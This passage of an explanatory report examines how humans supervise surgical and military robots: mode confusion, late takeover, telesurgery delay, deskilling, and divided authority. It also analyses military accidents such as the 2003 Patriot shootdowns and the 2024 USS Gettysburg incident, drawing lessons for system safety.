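Military robots can face a similar conflict when an order would break a safety limit. Suppose a pilot orders an uncrewed jet down to 150 m to hide it from radar, but its software enforces a minimum of 300 m over that terrain. The jet levels off at 300 m. If it has only acknowledged the order, the pilot will plan the next few minutes on the assumption that the jet is hidden, when enemy radar can detect it. A surgeon can feel the resistance when an instrument meets a virtual fixture, but the pilot learns of the conflict only if the jet reports which limit stopped it.

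One remedy is to teach the robot what a particular person wants. Colan and colleagues describe a camera robot that learned from surgeons and received better ratings after it adapted. However, this requires recordings of each surgeon, and a robot that keeps adapting is harder to predict.

Another approach is to let the controller intervene only when it predicts a failure. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a system for a person steering two robotic arms through delicate manipulation tasks outside surgery. They trained a program on recordings of successful and failed runs to score how likely the operator's current movement is to succeed. While the score stays above a threshold, the program applies no force to the hand controls. When the score falls below the threshold, the program pushes the controls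 towards a safer movement, and pushes harder as the score drops, but the operator can still resist. Zhou and colleagues report more successes and a lower workload than with ordinary teleoperation or other forms of shared control.

The drawback is that the program needs examples of failure. These are easy to collect on a laboratory bench, but a surgical version would have to get them from simulators or animal tissue, because researchers cannot injure patients to train it. Zhou and colleagues also labelled every moment of a failed run as bad, including correct movements before the mistake, so a program trained this way may sometimes push against a good movement.

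### Mode confusion

Mode confusion can happen whenever the same input has different effects in different modes. The machine changes mode, the person misses or forgets the change, and their next action has an effect they did not intend. At many surgical consoles, for example, a pedal switches the hand controls from the instruments to the camera. A surgeon who wrongly believes the pedal is down may move a hand to shift the view and instead drag an instrument through tissue.

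An operator who directs several drones has to remember which mode each one is in. Suppose four drones wait for approval before they act, but an hour ago the operator switched the fifth to a mode in which it acts unless the operator vetoes its plan. When the fifth drone displays a new plan, the operator assumes it will wait for approval and finishes another job first, but the drone carries out the plan ten seconds later.

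Nobody knows how often mode confusion happens in either setting. People usually discover it when the machine does something unexpected, and they may then report that the machine moved by itself. Some of the uncommanded movements in the FDA reports could therefore be cases of mode confusion, but the counts do not separate them from real malfunctions. Public accounts of the CCA flights do not mention it. The idea that mode confusion matters for surgical and military robots rests mainly on experience with airliners, whose crews have long had trouble following what the flight management system is doing.

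One remedy is to display the mode more clearly, but a display also takes attention. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) studied 24 US Army aviators as they did several tasks at once on a computer, while software estimated their workload and could take over part of the work. The display showed what the automation was doing and why in some sessions but not in others. With the extra information, the aviators had a higher workload, were worse at multitasking and at monitoring the system, and understood and predicted the situation less well.

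Vogl and colleagues recommend leaving such information off the screen by default and showing it on demand or during selected phases of flight. This would be risky for mode indicators, because an operator who is confused about the mode does not know to ask. The experiment tested the automation's state and its reasons together, so the reasons may have caused most of the extra work. A single word that shows who has control takes much less time to read than an explanation.

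A designer can also make a mode last only while the person holds a button, as in the guidewire experiment. The person then knows which mode is active by whether they are pressing the button. But the button occupies a hand, and no pilot could hold one down for each of four jets throughout a patrol. Removing modes also works, but the machine can then no longer do what those modes allowed.

### Late takeover

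A surgeon who is supervising a robot rather than steering it may be looking at another screen when something goes wrong. Before acting, the surgeon has to notice the problem, work out what the robot has done, decide what to do and find the right control. Meanwhile, the robot may keep moving, or it may stop and leave a half-finished stitch under tension.

A 2014 meta-analysis tested whether more automation makes such takeovers worse. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises it and explains the term "lumberjack effect": the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. The analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation on the same task. A higher degree meant that the machine did more of a function, or took over later functions such as choosing and carrying out an action.

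More automation was associated with better performance and lower workload while the machine worked, but also with poorer situation awareness and poorer performance when the machine failed. The average rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 in routine work and −0.34 when people had to resume the task by hand. A correlation of 1 would mean that performance rose with every step up in automation, and −1 would mean that it fell with every step.

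The harm seemed greatest where automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. A person who only watches the automation choose has less need to keep track of the situation than one who has to choose each action. This finding should carry less weight than the overall pattern, because it comes from a subset of six experiments, and only nine of the original 18 measured takeover. Most of the participants were students.

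In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the same trade-off. More automation did not worsen the crews' response to failures, and on one measure it improved their situation awareness. They concluded that the model offers little to designers of complex systems.

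Wickens and colleagues, some of whom co-wrote the original meta-analysis, object that in the simulator a plant valve failed to close while the software that assisted the crew kept working. Good assistance should help a crew deal with a broken valve, so the study does not show how crews would cope if the assistance itself failed. Wickens and colleagues add that the study did not measure routine performance, that eight crews per condition may have been too few, and that the operators' own ratings did fit the trade-off. They accept that the trade-off's importance in real workplaces remains an open question.

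The distinction between a failing plant and failing software is useful in surgery. When a blood vessel bleeds, the plant (the patient) is failing but the robot still works, so it may help the surgeon by holding the camera steady. The same surgeon may struggle if the robot stops halfway through a row of stitches it was placing by itself. An experiment on only one of these emergencies would be poor evidence about the other.

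Results from a simulated weapon-release task are consistent with the idea that making choices keeps people alert. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared two ways of dividing the task between pilot and computer. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but left the final release to them than when the computer did everything. Based on performance alone, the paper recommends leaving the final release to the pilot.

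Keeping the person involved in decisions is therefore a plausible remedy, but the automation then saves less time and work than intended. The aviators in the experiment by Vogl and colleagues also kept a better understanding of the situation when they agreed to each handover than when the software imposed it. However, an overloaded pilot may be too busy to respond to a request for consent.

Software might also monitor the supervisor. *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022) suggests that future systems could detect when an operator is likely to handle a takeover poorly. A surgical robot could then slow down or pause before anything goes wrong. However, each false alarm would interrupt the operation, and a surgeon who experienced many of them would probably ask for the feature to be switched off.

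### Delay and lost connection

A surgeon operating over a long-distance link sees where the instrument was a moment ago, and each command takes another moment to arrive, by which time the tissue may have moved. Suppose the surgeon sees the tip 5 mm short of its target and moves the hand to close the gap. If the picture does not change at once, the surgeon may move further, and the tip overshoots. The correction also arrives late. *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model* cites a review in which small delays did not disrupt the approach to a target, but longer ones made the instrument swing back and forth.

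#### How much delay is acceptable?

Researchers in early studies accepted long delays. *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications* describes one study in which any delay below 700 milliseconds (ms) was acceptable and another in which the maximum was about 600 ms. Many such experiments used stationary targets.

Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, put the target on a platform that moved sideways by 1 cm, 12 times a minute, to imitate movements such as breathing. If the platform swung 1 cm to each side of its centre, it reached about 12.6 mm/s, so at its fastest it moved 1.3 mm during a delay of 100 ms and 3.8 mm during 300 ms. The 34 participants ranged from medical students to surgeons with experience of robotic operations. In the hardest task, they moved rings from one set of rods to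 another with both hands:

| Delay | Time to transfer the rings |
|---|---|
| None | 40.7 s |
| 70 ms | 47.0 s |
| 100 ms | 51.2 s |
| 150 ms | 58.7 s |

At each delay of 150 ms or more, participants took significantly longer on all four tasks than at the next shorter delay. Mistakes such as dropped rings rose steeply between 200 and 300 ms. At shorter delays, participants could apparently avoid mistakes by working more slowly. A surgeon can do that during calm dissection but not while a vessel is bleeding.

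Nankaku and colleagues conclude that delays of up to 100 ms may be acceptable. They based this limit partly on a comparison between surgeons experienced in robotic operations, who worked with a delay, and less experienced people, who worked without one. At 100 ms, the two groups performed about equally well on most tasks. This test is lenient because a delay could cancel out much of the benefit of a surgeon's experience and still pass, and only five participants had that experience. All participants also tried the delays in increasing order, so practice probably hid some of the harm.

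#### Connections in recent operations

The first transatlantic operation, in 2001, had a round-trip delay of about 155 ms between New York and Strasbourg, according to *From the operating room to the cloud*. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* reports a similar average delay, 164 ms, for four recent operations between Asia and the Middle East, over a much longer round trip of 28,000 km. The local surgeon never had to take over. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so the distance alone accounts for some 140 ms of the 164 ms. Better equipment could remove at most the remaining 24 ms or so, and the total would still exceed the limit that Nankaku and colleagues propose.

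Over short distances, the network adds very little delay. Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system*, report a delay of about 12 ms in five operations between two sites 5 km apart in São Paulo. This figure comes from the console display at the end of each operation and may not include the time needed to compress and decompress the video. Nankaku and colleagues counted about 50 ms for that step, so by their method a link with 12 ms of network delay could have a total delay of roughly 60 ms. A hospital's figure is comparable with a laboratory limit only if both include the same sources of delay.

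Hospitals do not agree on a limit for delay either. *Implementation and preliminary clinical application of a robotic thoracic telesurgery program* describes a safety protocol with a threshold of 200 ms, while Artifon and colleagues let the remote surgeon judge when the delay had become unacceptable. In a 2026 letter, *Latency thresholds in telesurgery*, Asif, Javaid and colleagues ask whether current clinical claims are over-optimistic. Their doubt is reasonable, because a handful of planned operations without complications shows that a delay is workable when things go well but gives little evidence about whether a surgeon could manage a sudden haemorrhage under the same delay.

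#### When the link breaks

Disconnected cables interrupted two recent remote operations. In the first São Paulo operation, a prostate removal, a cable came loose beside the patient. The network between the hospitals still worked, but the remote surgeon lost control of the robot, and a surgeon at the bedside completed about the last ten minutes. *Feasibility and safety of remote robotic hepatectomy* reports that a disconnected network cable interrupted one of a series of liver operations in China for about three minutes. That link ran for 1,200 km over a dedicated optical line of the highest grade. Checking and duplicating the local cables might have prevented the São Paulo failure, but a better line between the hospitals would not have.

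The main remedy in São Paulo was a bedside surgeon who could finish the operation alone. Artifon and colleagues accepted only patients for whom such a surgeon was available. This rule protects patients but limits telesurgery to hospitals that already have a competent surgeon, where it can add a specialist's skill.

Armed forces more often respond to delay by giving the robot more autonomy. The operator then becomes a supervisor and faces the problem of late takeover instead.

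### Loss of skill

If a machine regularly does part of a job, people get less practice at that part. Their skill may decline, and the machine's work hides the loss until the machine fails. For example, a surgeon who has done nearly all recent operations with a robot may have to open the abdomen by hand in an emergency, or a pilot who has left most of the flying to the autopilot may have to take over a damaged aircraft.

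The best-known measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera. No robot is involved; the doctor controls the camera throughout, and AI software marks possible growths on the video. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients.

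The drop is worrying, but the study did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so the patients may have differed, or detection may have changed for another reason within those few months. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss among clinicians.

A Norwegian trial has since failed to find one. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

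| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they used AI was significant. Between the first period and the last, six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed the same. This split looks more like chance than a general loss of skill.

Both studies can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, doctors may have been waiting for a marker that never appeared rather than forgetting what a growth looks like. Even a temporary loss would matter in an operating room, because a surgeon has no time to readjust when a robot fails during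 an operation.

Using AI during training might even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with it did better in their later colonoscopies, although the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

None of this measures how well a surgeon operates by hand after years with a robot. The skill of steering an instrument may fade at a different rate from the skill of spotting a growth on a screen. Vogl and colleagues warn that pilots who rely heavily on automation may lose skills through lack of practice, but their experiment did not test this. Such a loss is plausible in both professions, but its size is unknown.

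Regular practice without the machine is the natural remedy, but the more the machine helps, the more patients lose during that practice. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors would find a polyp of at least 5 mm in about eight fewer patients per 100 colonoscopies without AI than with it. The experienced doctors gained nothing measurable from the AI, so practising without it would do their patients little harm. Simulators avoid the risk to patients, but they take staff time and may not reproduce the situation in which the skill matters.

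### Gaps in authority

Adding a second person to a team sometimes makes it less safe, because each person may relax when the other is there. Suppose that one operator watching a drone alone would notice 90% of its errors. Two operators who watched equally well and independently would together miss 1%. But if each relaxed and noticed only 60%, together they would miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, more than the 10% that one operator would miss alone.

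The gap is widest during a transfer of control. A fighter pilot who is about to attack might pass an uncrewed jet to an operator on the ground. If the pilot believes the transfer is complete while the operator is still waiting for it, nobody is watching the jet. In an operating room, the surgeon at the console may assume the bedside assistant is checking the robot's arms for collisions while the assistant is busy with the suction tube.

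The opposite problem is that two people can command the same robot. The Chinese liver operations had a console in each city. When a broken link is restored, the remote surgeon may try to resume while the local surgeon is still holding tissue with the same instruments. The local surgeon would see an instrument move for no apparent reason and might release the tissue or pull against it.

The São Paulo team tried to prevent this with a protocol. They defined the reasons for a takeover in advance and rehearsed the procedure. During a takeover, the bedside surgeon took control at once, the two sites confirmed the change aloud, and the remote surgeon stayed at the console in case the link recovered. The one real takeover went smoothly, but Artifon and colleagues point out that a single event can't establish that the protocol works. Spoken confirmation also depends on a working voice link. The Chinese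 team carried speech and live pictures over a separate 5G connection, so the surgeons could still talk if the robot's own line failed.

A stricter remedy is to build the rule into the software, so that the robot obeys only one person at a time, shows everyone who that is, and changes hands only after one person offers control and the other accepts. But if the person in control cannot answer, someone else needs a way to override them, which again makes it possible for two people to command the robot at once.

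Time limits can settle who commands a jet when its link is unreliable. For example, the pilot's authority might lapse after 60 seconds without contact, and the ground operator might gain it after 70. The two could not command the jet at the same time as long as their clocks agreed to within ten seconds, but nobody could command it during the ten seconds between the two limits. Shortening that gap would increase the risk of an overlap.

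### Is a human supervisor enough of a safeguard?

People who defend autonomous robots often point out that a human is watching and can stop them. A simple calculation shows how much protection this gives. Suppose that a robot is moving a cutting tool at 5 mm/s when the tool turns towards a blood vessel. The supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to see the movement, recognise it as a mistake and press the stop button:

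5 mm/s × 1.5 s = 7.5 mm

Even if the robot halts the moment it receives the command, the tool travels 7.5 mm before it stops. If the vessel is 3 mm away, the tool reaches it after 0.6 seconds, while the supervisor is still working out what is happening. A link with a round-trip delay of 164 ms would add 0.8 mm. If the supervisor is looking elsewhere and takes five seconds to respond, the tool travels 25 mm.

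Slowing the robot is more dependable than relying on a more alert supervisor. A supervisor who always reacted within half a second would stop the tool after 2.5 mm, only half a millimetre short of the vessel, and nobody can keep reacting that quickly for a whole operation. If the supervisor needs 1.5 seconds, the tool must move no faster than 2 mm/s to stop within 3 mm. A 60 mm cut then takes 30 seconds instead of 12.

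An automatic stop that reacted in 0.05 seconds would let the tool travel only 0.25 mm at its original speed. However, it can respond only to what its sensors measure. If the software has misclassified the vessel as a strip of fat, the stop will not act, and a surgeon who recognises the vessel is the only remaining protection.

The claim that supervision is enough is therefore false as a general rule, but supervision works well where errors are slow, visible and reversible. The guidewire experiment in plastic arteries met all three conditions. Clinicians could watch the wire enter the wrong branch, take back control and pull it out. Other errors lack at least one of these properties, and the missing property determines which additional safeguard would help:

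| Error | Slow? | Visible? | Reversible? | Most useful safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot spaces two stitches too far apart | Yes | Yes | Usually | Supervision |
| A drone searches the wrong valley | Yes | Yes, on a map | Yes, apart from lost time | Supervision |
| A cutting tool turns towards a vessel 3 mm away | No | Yes | No | A lower speed or an automatic stop |
| A robot mills bone 2 mm from the planned place | Yes | Hardly | No | A separate check of the bone's position |
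| An uncrewed jet fires at the wrong aircraft | No | Perhaps | No | Approval before release |

Requiring approval lets a person decide while there is still time to think, and it can be limited to the steps that need it. The robot that worked on pig gallbladders performed 17 steps. A surgeon can usually release a bad grasp or remove a misplaced clip, but cannot easily undo a cut through the wrong duct. If the robot waited for approval only before cutting the duct and the artery, the surgeon could consider those two decisions carefully instead of approving all 17 steps with little thought.

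## What have military accidents shown?

During the 2003 Iraq war, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Operators could have prevented both launches. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and missile launchers, and its computer classifies each object the radar tracks. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

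### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, two Tornados were returning to an air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British Board of Inquiry's findings on the second aircraft.

As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and the missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet.

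The Board named eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot and how the army used it. The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were based on missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's IFF also had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The aircrew could have followed a procedure for returning without IFF, but they had no reason to think they needed it.

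Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board thought this might have made it harder to obtain the codes. Without the equipment, the crew also lacked the wider picture of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado. One missing set of equipment may therefore have weakened two safeguards. Two independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten will fail together one time in 100, but if the same missing equipment causes every failure, they will fail together one time in ten.

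The Board also found that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting can save a misclassified aircraft, but if the target is a real anti-radiation missile, the crew may lose their radar and their lives.

### The F/A-18

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot from the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of the two losses. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that after the first one, commanders had the batteries put their launchers on standby. They wanted a second look at each target before the system could fire. On 2 April, by his account, this precaution failed as follows:

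1. Electromagnetic interference made the radar report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who coordinated several batteries, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare.
3. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired.
4. The interceptor switched to its own seeker as it neared the supposed target. It found no ballistic missile there, but it found the F/A-18.

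This is a clear case of mode confusion. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The commanders had tried to add an approval step, but the same action both prepared for a launch and approved it. A separate command to fire would have let the director prepare for a launch without approving it.

The official summary gives a different account. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the summary found that two batteries had misidentified the aircraft as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but explained neither finding. The difference affects the remedy. Better IFF could save an aircraft that the radar has detected and misclassified, but it can't correct a false track, because no aircraft is at that position to answer the query.

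### Decisions made before the war

In a 2005 summary, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes, but identified three shortfalls: identification friend or foe (IFF) performed very poorly, air-defence systems shared too little information, and the Patriot's largely automatic operation did not suit the war.

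According to Hawley, engineers adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a system built to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where almost nothing friendly would have been flying. The Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 coalition sorties in Iraq and only nine engagements of ballistic missiles. If the computer had mistaken one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have made about four false missile classifications alongside nine correct ones, so nearly a third would have been wrong. The same error rate would hardly have mattered in the war Safeguard was designed for.

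Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that operational tests had already shown the Patriot system misclassifying targets, but that this information did not reach operators' training. The Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 had strengthened confidence in it. According to a 2003 army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to maintain situation awareness had "atrophied".

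Accounts of the crews' training differ, but they can all be accurate. The British Board described the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, while a newspaper article reposted by the AI Incident Database called them inexperienced. The US Army's inquiry, as Hawley quotes it, judged the Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The inquiry criticised rote drills, and a crew whose courses consist of such drills can complete every one required and still be unprepared for a false alarm.

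It is less clear how much the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado decided. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile. The Defense Science Board describes the operating protocol as largely automatic but does not specify which mode that battery was using. If the crew had to approve the launch, they made the wrong decision in the minute they had. If the system was going to fire by itself, it would have done so unless they intervened within that minute, and their training gave them little reason to intervene.

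The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control. The Air Force's immediate response in 2003, after the second loss, went further by forbidding Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission. No more missiles came, so nobody found out how much the restriction would have weakened missile defence.

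The army later taught operators to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. His view deserves weight because he had access to the inquiries and observed crews. However, he had warned the army about automatic mode in 1992, so he had a personal stake in showing that the accidents were predictable.

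### The cruiser Gettysburg

Operator approval didn't prevent a similar accident in the Red Sea in December 2024. The US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The cruiser's captain decided to shoot. The Navy released its investigation a year later.

Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and anti-ship missiles at the carrier's group that night. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The Gettysburg's observers believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, but jets were still approaching the carrier. The two that the cruiser fired at were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew then mistook the first for an anti-ship cruise missile.

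The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser's IFF had been failing intermittently and that the people on watch did not know it wasn't working. The fault made a missing reply weaker evidence that a target was hostile. If a working IFF system gets an answer from 99 of every 100 friendly aircraft and never from a missile, a missing reply multiplies the odds that the target is hostile by 100, but if the system is broken, a missing reply does not change the odds. The Patriot crew faced the same problem when the Tornado did not answer. A display should therefore distinguish "no reply" from "IFF not working", although it can do this only for faults the system detects.

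Other sources of information were impaired. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the shooting. A radar aircraft overhead had problems with its radar.

The crew of the first jet saw the missile launch and assumed it was aimed at a drone. The missile then turned towards them, and both crew members ejected before it hit. The cruiser fired at the second jet about a minute later. Its pilot switched on the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

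The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, even though someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Many people had the authority or the means to intervene, but they first had to work out that the targets were friendly.

The investigation found that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had not helped plan that day's strikes. Investigators also found deficiencies in equipment and crew proficiency. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem was not limited to cruisers. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the automated command and weapons system on these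 ships.

### Uncrewed boats and an uncrewed jet

The US Navy had two accidents with autonomous boats off California in the summer of 2025. On 23 June, an uncrewed vessel flipped a support boat and the Navy stopped the test early, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. Rescuers recovered the support boat's captain from the water.

In July, an uncrewed boat stalled during another test. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second uncrewed boat struck the stalled boat from the side and vaulted over its deck, Reuters reported in August. *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) describes a video in which the second boat approaches at high speed. The video can't show whether that boat's software had detected the obstacle, or whether an operator could have stopped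 it in time. The operators may have been focused on the stalled boat when they needed to watch the moving one, but this is a guess.

GMT8 Press' *The US unmanned naval vessel team capsized during training* (2025), a short digest of the Reuters report, attributes both accidents to software malfunctions combined with human error. It also reports interrupted communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software, which would mean that coordination failed between two programs as well as between people and machines. But the digest is second-hand, relies on unnamed sources and garbles its account of the collision, so it is much weaker evidence than the Patriot and Gettysburg inquiries.

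The crash of a YFQ-42A on 6 April 2026 seems to have had a simpler cause. The uncrewed jet went down shortly after taking off from its maker's airport in the California desert, and nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity.

This type of autopilot starts with the movement it is meant to produce and calculates the control-surface settings needed to produce it. The right settings depend on the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. If the centre of gravity is further back than the software has calculated, for example, the same control movement will usually raise the nose more than intended.

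According to the published account, nobody misread a display or gave an ambiguous order. A clearer display or a better-trained operator would not have corrected the calculation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that the autopilot is separate from the mission software, which turns an operator's directions into manoeuvres. The crash is therefore evidence about whether the aircraft can fly safely, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a pilot can direct it.

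The company reached this finding in a joint investigation with the Air Force (Defense One, 2026), so it carries more weight than a manufacturer's statement alone. People still made the decisions that led to the software's use. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), David Alexander of General Atomics contrasts the new autopilot, with only about 43 flights, with the company's standard one, which has nearly 700,000. He adds that the customer wants the company to move quickly. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of four military cases including the Patriot losses, looks for causes of accidents in such decisions about how armed forces buy systems and develop their software.

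### How often, and compared with what?

Accident reports work backwards from a failure, so they are good at showing how several faults combined. Like the FDA's reports on surgical robots, they cannot give a failure rate by themselves. For the Patriot, the rate depends heavily on whether we divide the two friendly aircraft losses by engagements or by sorties. Two of the 11 engagements by US units hit friendly aircraft, and this 18% rate matters to a commander deciding whether to trust a launch. The rate that matters to a pilot deciding whether to fly is two losses in 41,000 coalition sorties, or about one in 20,000.

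Even with a suitable count, a single accident leaves the rate very uncertain. One crash in 43 flights is 2.3%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 1,700 to one in eight. General Atomics has also changed the software, so the old rate may no longer apply.

These inquiries also cannot establish whether people would have done better without the machine. Crews without an automated classification might have recognised the Tornado, but they might also have missed some of the nine ballistic missiles, which caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who had to control each engagement themselves. A fair comparison would give crews the same mixture of friendly aircraft, missiles and false tracks with and without automation, and nobody can reconstruct one from two shootdowns.

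### Hindsight, blame and secrecy

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how easily those involved could have foreseen it. The army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unwarranted and an obvious example of hindsight bias. He believed the launch crew never knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. Investigators can reduce this bias by reconstructing what each person's screen displayed at the time and asking other crews to respond to the same display without telling them the outcome.

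Officials insisted that all four major accidents of the Truman's deployment were preventable despite the pressure of combat, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). That may well be true, but "preventable" covers both what the Gettysburg's captain could have done in the moment and the IFF repairs the Navy could have made in the preceding months. Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023, and the captain's decisions would be easier to judge if compared with those of other captains who faced similar tracks.

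Public summaries can shift attention from equipment faults to the crew. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the Gettysburg shooting to a lack of joint training, of forceful backup on the cruiser and of cohesion in the strike group. It doesn't mention the faulty IFF or Link 16, which the investigation describes at length. The Navy also first blamed the crew after the destroyer John S. McCain collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. Later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software, as *Machine Failing* recounts.

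Operators can still be partly responsible for an accident. According to a Navy officer, key members of the Gettysburg's crew did not carry out steps that would have prevented the shooting. Better software alone would not teach them to do so. The commander of US naval forces in Europe and Africa also accepted part of the responsibility, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the group.

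Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to decide between such explanations. The full Defense Science Board report is classified, as are the army inquiries that Hawley quotes. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the findings on the F/A-18 took more than 20 months to appear, and that the public summary did not explain why the batteries had misidentified the jet. The Navy redacted many of the Gettysburg investigation's conclusions, including the action it took against individuals.

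Armed forces have good reasons to withhold some details. An enemy who knew exactly how the Patriot recognises an anti-radiation missile could design one that the system would not recognise. But the British summary of the Tornado inquiry shows how much can be published without revealing such details. In six pages it gives the sequence of events, the time the crew had and all eight contributory factors, and it criticises the classification criteria as too broad without disclosing them.

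## How can a human-robot team be shown to be safe?

One way to show that a team is safe is to test the robot and its operator separately, then combine the results. Suppose a robot heads for the wrong duct in one of every 50 gallbladder operations, and surgeons in a separate test stop 19 of every 20 such errors. Multiplying the two failure rates, 1/50 and 1/20, gives an estimate of one wrong cut in 1,000 operations.

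Suppose the manufacturer improves the software, and the robot makes this error only once in 200 operations. Surgeons who rarely see an error watch less closely, and after some months they miss one error in four. The team then cuts the wrong duct in 1/200 × 1/4 of operations, or one in 800. This makes the team slightly more dangerous than before, even though the robot makes a quarter as many errors. Testing the robot and the surgeons separately would not reveal this, because the surgeons become less watchful only after they have used the robot for a while.

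The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists the conditions that must hold before engineers can analyse the parts of a system separately. The parts must operate independently, they must behave the same alone as together, there must be no feedback loops between them, and their interactions must be simple enough to examine in pairs. A surgeon and a robot that respond to each other break at least the first three conditions.

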